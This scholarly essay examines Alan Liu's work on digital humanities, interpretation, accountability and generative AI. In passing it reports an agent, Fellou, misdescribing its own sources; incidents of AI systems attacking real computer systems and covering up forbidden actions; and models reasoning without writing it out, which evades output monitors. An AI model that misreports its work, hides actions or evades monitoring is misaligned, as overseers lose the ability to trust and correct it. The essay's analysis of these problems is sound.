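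Liu concluded that the machine's results don't cross from a purely machine side to a purely human one, because neither side exists. He described digital humanities as "repeatedly coadjusting human concepts and machine technologies" until each temporarily stabilizes the other. This is the best explanation he has given of the influence he later claimed in Paderborn. It also led him to question the findings, because according to the thesaurus, concrete words tended to enter English before abstract ones, whereas in the novels the abstract words came first. He didn't think this refuted Heuser and Le-Khac, but he wanted them to test how exceptional the nineteenth century was.

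A search with no hypothesis can surprise people. The researchers tried the unlikely seed word "hard" by luck, and it produced one of their two main discoveries. This is compatible with Liu's argument, which concerns what happens next, when somebody has to say what the surprise means. He is less convincing where he suggests that the concept must already exist when the signal appears, since people sometimes form a new concept because a pattern puzzles them. However, he softens this requirement to knowing roughly where the meaning would go.

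### Limits before anyone reads a result

Dobson finds the problem earlier than Liu does, in the software that prepares the texts. Two tools in Scikit-learn, a popular programming package, turn a collection into a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. One keeps a list of which word each column stands for. The other saves memory by keeping no list and using a one-way code to convert words into column numbers. A researcher who uses the second tool may discover that a column separates ballads from songs but be unable to say which word it stands for, and no method of interpretation, however explicit, would help her.

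Even with the list, a successful result can mean very little. Dobson trained two classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, on early English ballads, prayers and songs. They were right about 92% and 94% of the time on 2,000 test texts. Since only 116 of these were ballads, a program that missed every ballad could still have scored 94%. The first classifier found 41% of the ballads, and the word it weighted most heavily in recognising them was "pdf". The word came from comments marking the scanned pages, which an earlier step had left in the text and which happened to be most frequent in the ballads. The second classifier relied on different words, such as "did", "thy" and "thou". Dobson writes that it handled ballads less well, though by the essay's figures it found more of them (58%) and also wrongly labelled more other texts as ballads.

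Dobson remarks that people seldom take a classifier's features through the hermeneutic circle, interpreting the features and the category in light of each other. The "pdf" case shows why they should. The machine found a pattern without anyone having a hypothesis about file formats, but only a person who knew what a ballad and a PDF were could see that the pattern came from the files and not from the ballads. This supports Liu's doubt about the blank slate. The Interpretation Protocol's record starts from a finished model, so it would have left out the faulty step.

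*Assessing Data Workflows for Common Data 'Moves' Across Disciplines* (Liu, 2017) had already proposed a remedy for the earlier steps. It recommended that humanists borrow systems from the sciences that record every stage of a computation as a graph. The points stand for datasets, algorithms and results, and the arrows show which depends on which. Provenance standards add a record of where the data came from and who changed them. In Dobson's experiment, such a graph would have let a reader trace the odd word "pdf" back to the step that extracted the text. It would also have shown which tool built the table, so that anyone who still had the texts could rebuild it with the words attached.

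Dobson would probably call this necessary but insufficient, since the essay argues that open methods and data do not guarantee that readers can understand the claims. In *Data Moves* (2020), a revised version of the proposal, Liu partly answers this point with an idea from the humanities. Researchers eventually have to tell the story of how they analysed their data, whatever method they used, so he suggests comparing the steps of a workflow with the "moves" or motifs that scholars of folktales and other narratives have long catalogued.

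The story matters because these graphs are typically acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, while coadjusting concepts and machines involves returning to earlier steps. When a researcher dislikes a topic, cleans the texts again and builds another model, the graph can record this only as a new branch with a second version of everything. It shows that she went back but not what bothered her. Liu's recent work on *AI Virtue* is a small example. He published his models in a downloadable kit with notes on how he made them, and he discloses that ChatGPT and Claude helped label the topics and that he edited some of the labels after getting to know the topics and the articles behind them. A graph could record each edit, but he would have to explain in words what he had read that changed his mind.

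## Responsibility, values and generative AI

Responsibility became an explicit theme for Liu in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Theses on Large Language Models and ‘Good’ Writing*, a thread of eight Mastodon posts, Liu (2022) wrote that society would soon have to decide which values of "good" writing to hand over to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. People would keep a "smaller or restructured" range of writing's functions, for which society could recognise and reward them and hold them responsible.

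Liu developed the idea in a speech to graduating English majors, *What is Good Writing in the Age of ChatGPT?* (2023). He borrowed the notion of epistemic values from philosophy, meaning the qualities for which people praise knowledge or a knower, such as accuracy, transparency or creativity. Different jobs call for different combinations of these values. A good editor is accurate, objective and thorough, and a good investigative journalist is also ethical and brave. Liu thought that employers would probably stop hiring people in the same way to write standard business prose, and that people's responsibility would gradually shift to less predictable qualities, such as creativity, ethics and "speaking truth to power".

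Liu says which functions people will remain responsible for, but not who is responsible for the functions they delegate. This makes his account a theory of the division of labour more than of responsibility, because people can delegate a task and still be responsible for it. A newspaper that leaves its fact-checking to a language model, for example, is still responsible for the errors.

In *AI Virtue*, posted in July 2026, Liu asks who will get the credit for knowledge work done with AI, who will be "held accountable" for it, and which organisations, governments and other bodies will handle both. He doesn't claim to have the answer for society as a whole and offers suggestions only for the intellectual part of it.

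### A record and someone who answers for it

Accountability means being answerable to someone for a result, with reasons and records that others can examine. The Interpretation Protocol supplies reasons and records, which make an interpretation traceable, but it doesn't establish who must be answered to.

Suppose a charity publishes a report on how newspapers cover refugees. An analyst builds a topic model, a language model labels the topics, and a manager approves the text. One label is wrong, so the report falsely accuses a newspaper of hostility to refugees. A complete log would let anyone find the label, the prompt that produced it and when the manager approved the text. But contracts, professional rules and law, not the log, determine whether the analyst had a duty to check the labels, whether the manager could approve them unread, and whether the newspaper can demand a correction.

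Accountability can also exist without traceability. An editor is accountable for a false article even if nobody can work out how the error got in. Records make accountability fairer and more useful, because without them she can apologise but can't explain the error, and she may blame the wrong person.

Liu cites the medievalist Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record*, on England from 1066 to 1307, to show how long it took to develop the practices, institutions and laws that let people trust writing. Before that, Liu told the graduates, counterfeit documents were everywhere in early literate societies. If the parallel holds, better logs for AI will not be enough until institutions support them.

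### Mapping values in 553 articles

*AI Virtue* is mainly a study of how scholars talk about AI. Liu collected 553 English-language journal articles from 2024 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their titles. Of these, 227 were the highly cited articles in Web of Science, a large citation index, and 326 came from its index of arts and humanities journals. He searched the second index separately because his February 2025 search for highly cited articles found none in the arts and humanities. He had to download and clean the articles by hand, which limited their number. He also left out preprints, where much technical work on AI first appears.

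He then made topic models and word embeddings of both sets. The largest topics in the highly cited set concern healthcare, business, education and policy. For each topic he read a sample of the articles most strongly associated with it, although the protocol's questionnaire for comparing topics did not require this.

His main complaint after this reading is that writers jump between fixed scales, such as the individual user, the firm and society, without connecting them. One article, on a system for staging breast cancer, switches from overworked doctors and their patients to the technical model and the hospital's records. Another begins with students who use AI "just for fun" and ends with "racial technocapitalism". Liu thinks these scales date from before AI and may become obsolete because of it. For example, "user plus AI" poorly describes how Anthropic's Claude could run by early 2026,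 as a team in which one session of the model assigns tasks to others that communicate among themselves.

Liu's complaint is only partly fair. He gives few examples, and an article on diagnosing breast cancer doesn't need a theory of society. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with his question about accountability. Users, firms and governments are the parties that people currently know how to hold to account, and a court has to name a defendant. A framework in which "agents and processes" merge across scales might describe AI better but make it harder to say who owes whom an explanation. Liu sets aside the most radical version, in which philosophers treat people and machines as shifting assemblages, but he doesn't address this problem.

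Liu proposes instead to map the epistemic values in the discourse around AI. A researcher starts from one value word, looks up its neighbours in the word embedding, and uses any new value words as the next starting points. In the arts and humanities set, "responsibly" leads to "honestly" and then to "creatively". The eventual aim is to find groups of values that represent norms. One of his hypothetical groups contains "transparent", "accountable", "responsible" and "trustworthy".

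Nearness in an embedding is weak evidence for a norm. "Responsibly", "honestly" and "creatively" may be near each other just because they fit the same slot in "students should use AI ...". Liu also adjusted an embedding that others had trained to his articles, so some of the nearness may come from the texts it was first trained on. And even if scholars habitually use "transparent" and "accountable" together, it doesn't follow that being transparent makes anybody accountable.

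His case study is creativity. These are the shares of all words in each set, with one range for "creative" and "creativity" in the highly cited articles:

| Word | Highly cited articles | Arts and humanities articles |
|---|---|---|
| creative | 0.050–0.063% | 0.144% |
| creativity | 0.050–0.063% | 0.083% |
| innovation | 0.246% | 0.079% |
| innovative | 0.039% | 0.024% |

"Innovation" is about three times as common in the highly cited articles, while "creative" is 2.3 to 2.9 times as common in the arts and humanities. Liu finds neither result surprising because he regards "innovation" as the business world's substitute for creativity. The difference for the word "creativity" is smaller, at 1.3 to 1.7 times.

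Unless Liu removed licence notices before counting, his figures for "creative" probably include some copyright text. This would be the same kind of error as when "pdf" helped Dobson's classifier recognise ballads. Many open-access articles end with a notice about their Creative Commons licence, and Liu says he left "commons" out of his list of words found near "creative" for this reason. But the second most frequent word on the list for the arts and humanities is "intended", and a common version of the notice includes the phrase "intended use". That version also contains "Creative Commons" four times. In an 8,000-word article, four occurrences come to 0.05%, about as much as the whole figure for the highly cited set.

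Even clean counts would not reveal norms. "AI is creative" and "AI will never be creative" add equally to the count for "creative". People may also talk most about a value when they disagree about it or feel its absence, so a rise in "accountable" could reflect a lack of accountability. Liu is aware that the method is rough, and suggests that grounded theory, controlled vocabularies and experts from different fields could improve it. These would help establish how writers use a word, but finding out whether a value works as a norm would also require looking at what happens to people who violate it.

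### An interpreter who uses AI

Liu's own work shows how easily a single scholar can remain accountable. He discloses under his own name that he found the statistically weaker topic model easier to interpret and that chatbots helped label the topics, so a critic knows whom to ask. But the critic can't tell from the disclosure how far the chatbots' suggestions shaped his reading. Hingmire and colleagues found that people fix on the words that stand out to them. A ready-made label could have the same effect, and correcting a label is different from thinking of one while looking at a bare list of words.

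Agents are harder to follow, because they also decide what to look for. In *Humanities Definitions Research Project*, Liu (2025) tested Fellou, a web browser with an AI agent that plans and runs searches. He asked it to collect 100 definitions of the humanities, with quotations, citations and countries. He was impressed by how it structured the search and reported its progress, and thought the results were useful raw material.

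But he also found that Fellou mixed quotations with paraphrases, even after he told it to separate them. The paraphrases were accurate in essence, but a reader couldn't tell whose words they were. Fellou credited one definition to a university's humanities centre, which was quoting the legislation that the National Endowment for the Humanities uses. Fourteen of the items came from a single essay. Fellou did not indicate what neighbouring areas it had passed over, a gap that Liu connects to interpretability and explainability. It also had no way to put websites or files off limits in advance, and when a long job failed, he couldn't tell which parts it had finished.

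Fellou's summary has another fault, which Liu doesn't mention. Its list of sources consulted includes Google Scholar, JSTOR and government websites but omits Wikipedia, which the summary credits nine times. An agent's description of its work is therefore another output that somebody has to interpret and check, and it can't replace a log that other software keeps.

A year later, on a panel at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 30 October 2026, Liu showed visualisations in which Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the state of the humanities in 2056. He had given the same prompt to leading models from OpenAI and Google and found their results generic. He found Claude's "deeply interesting", and it seemed to him to draw on substantive information. He asked how researchers could produce such a prediction from "knowably-sourced" data, both quantitative and qualitative, which extended his 2018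 demand for provenance to forecasts. Known sources would let others dispute the prediction, but would not make it true or make anyone answerable for plans that a university based on it.

### From topic models to language models

Much of the 2020 argument also applies to generative AI. Liu saw slack in topic models, and there is similar slack in the wording of a prompt, the random choice among likely words and the version of the model. Explicit procedures are just as useful with generative AI. A researcher could record every prompt, rejected answer and edited label, much as WE1S recorded observations on topics.

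However, a topic model returns a list of words that plainly needs interpretation, whereas a language model returns finished sentences. A reader who sees "student, campus, faculty" knows that she is supplying the label, but she may not notice that anything is left to decide when she reads "AI in Education and Academic Writing", one of the labels in *AI Virtue*. She can also look up a topic model's probabilities because they belong to words, but the billions of numbers inside a language model have no such labels, and many companies keep them private. Liu's interpreter of 2020 could take her time, but an agent may have deleted a file before anyone reads what it did. An interpreter of agents therefore also needs the power to stop them, which belongs to the approver's role in the loop rather than the interpreter's.

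Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, make the most systematic attempt to apply hermeneutics to these newer systems. Liu is not among the 38 authors, though Dobson and Heuser are. Their subject is evaluation. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with agreed answers. Kommers and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit cultural work such as writing a letter or composing a song, and that three challenges of interpretation are built into generative AI:

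- **Situatedness:** meaning depends on context. A reader today has a different relation to *Huckleberry Finn* from a reader in nineteenth-century America, so an answer with no apparent viewpoint conceals one.
- **Plurality:** several interpretations can be valid at once, and what one community calls bias may be what another values.
- **Ambiguity:** interpretations conflict, and a poem or conversation may lose its interest if a system resolves every uncertainty.

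They derive three principles for benchmarks from these. First, evaluation should be iterative, running over several exchanges, because some behaviour appears only then. They cite a study in which a model's "relationship building" with users emerged after multiple turns. Second, benchmarks should include people and assess what a person and a model produce together. Third, benchmarks should measure cultural context as well as output, for example by comparing how Chinese and American viewers judge the same kind of AI-generated video.

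The principles are sensible, and the second comes close to Liu's question about how people learn from machines. The theory behind them is weaker. Kommers and colleagues describe language models as "context machines" that "do" interpretation, though not as people do. They suggest that a model preserves ambiguity because it selects from several probable next words. But uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about meaning. A model that has memorised an ambiguous poem will assign almost all the probability to the correct next word each time, even though the poem's meaning is still ambiguous.

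They also compare self-attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others in a passage, to the hermeneutic circle. The comparison fits the model's writing better than it fits self-attention. Halfway through its account of a "novel", a language model can reclassify the book as a memoir and revise the account, which no topic model can do.

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) put the emphasis on people instead. The first of the eight claims in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* is that "models make words, but people make meaning". Meredith Martin and Maria Antoniak co-wrote both this paper and *Computational hermeneutics*, so the positions are presumably compatible, perhaps because "doing" interpretation stops short of making meaning. Klein and colleagues' wording is safer for accountability because it keeps attention on people who can answer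 for what they make of a text.

Kommers and colleagues want evaluation to judge whether a response is appropriate within a cultural framework. They don't say who should decide when communities disagree, or who is responsible when a model passes the benchmark and then causes harm. Better interpretation would help with these questions, but they are institutional and it would not settle them.

### Reading the output and reading the model

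All these proposals rely on people reading what a model produces. There is good reason to doubt that this is enough, because an output doesn't show how the model produced it. A correct answer can come from sound reasoning or from a memorised solution, and an agent's explanation of its choice may have little to do with what caused that choice. Close reading has always revealed little about causes. Literary critics rarely need to know what Wordsworth was thinking, but someone deciding whether an agent will delete files again needs to know what caused it to delete them.

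The other reason is volume. Suppose an organisation runs 100 agent sessions a day and each leaves a 20,000-word record. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours to read the two million words produced in one day. Distant reading was meant for this situation, but it finds patterns, so it can miss one serious failure among thousands of harmless sessions. A second language model could read everything and flag suspicious cases, but somebody would then have to interpret that model too.

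Researchers at the AI companies share the first worry. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team therefore wants to monitor models' internal activity directly.

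According to Lindsey, translating a network's internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining the mechanism, and Anthropic already builds monitors on such translations, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. This is a real answer to the complaint that humanists see only the surface, but the translation is itself a text, and people still have to decide what it means and whether to believe it. Someone who knows both languages can check a translation from Spanish, but nobody reads a network's internal activity natively. Researchers therefore have to test a translation in other ways, such as altering the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the text.

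The tools can also improve a company's account of what went wrong. Lindsey mentions investigations of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and says the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For a closed model, though, the company whose system misbehaved also controls access to the evidence. Outsiders may receive a detailed, well-traced explanation that they cannot check. Accountability would require a regulator, court or independent investigator with the right to inspect the model.

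### Studying AI by building

The problem of access is especially serious for Liu because he has long wanted humanists to study technology by building it. In 2016, in drafts for a book, he argued that digital humanists should critique infrastructure, the social and technical systems that both enable and constrain people's lives, and that they should do so by making and changing such systems themselves. He calls this field critical infrastructure studies and has edited a book on it with Urszula Pawlicka-Deger and James Smithies.

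In a short keynote for the Australian National University on 20 August 2026, Liu asked whether "big AI" halts this programme. A humanities department can build a website, an archive or a topic model, but it can't build a leading language model because of the scale, complexity, cost and unresolved questions of intellectual property. Klein and colleagues make the related argument that limited access to computing power lets corporations capture the field.

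Liu wondered whether critics would have to cultivate their own garden, as in Voltaire's *Candide*, and work only with local, open-source, walled-off or toy systems. A scholar who runs a small open model can inspect its internal activity, alter it and publish every step. Liu could do none of this with the models behind Fellou. But the scholar's findings may not apply to the much larger systems most people use.

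The alternative Liu raised was to find "less proper, fastidious, and clean" ways of working with big AI that are still acceptable. He had already tried some himself. For *AI Virtue*, he had Claude write the scripts for the interactive displays of his word embeddings and then customised them. Building with a commercial model taught him something about what the model can do, but it did not let him see how Anthropic had made it.
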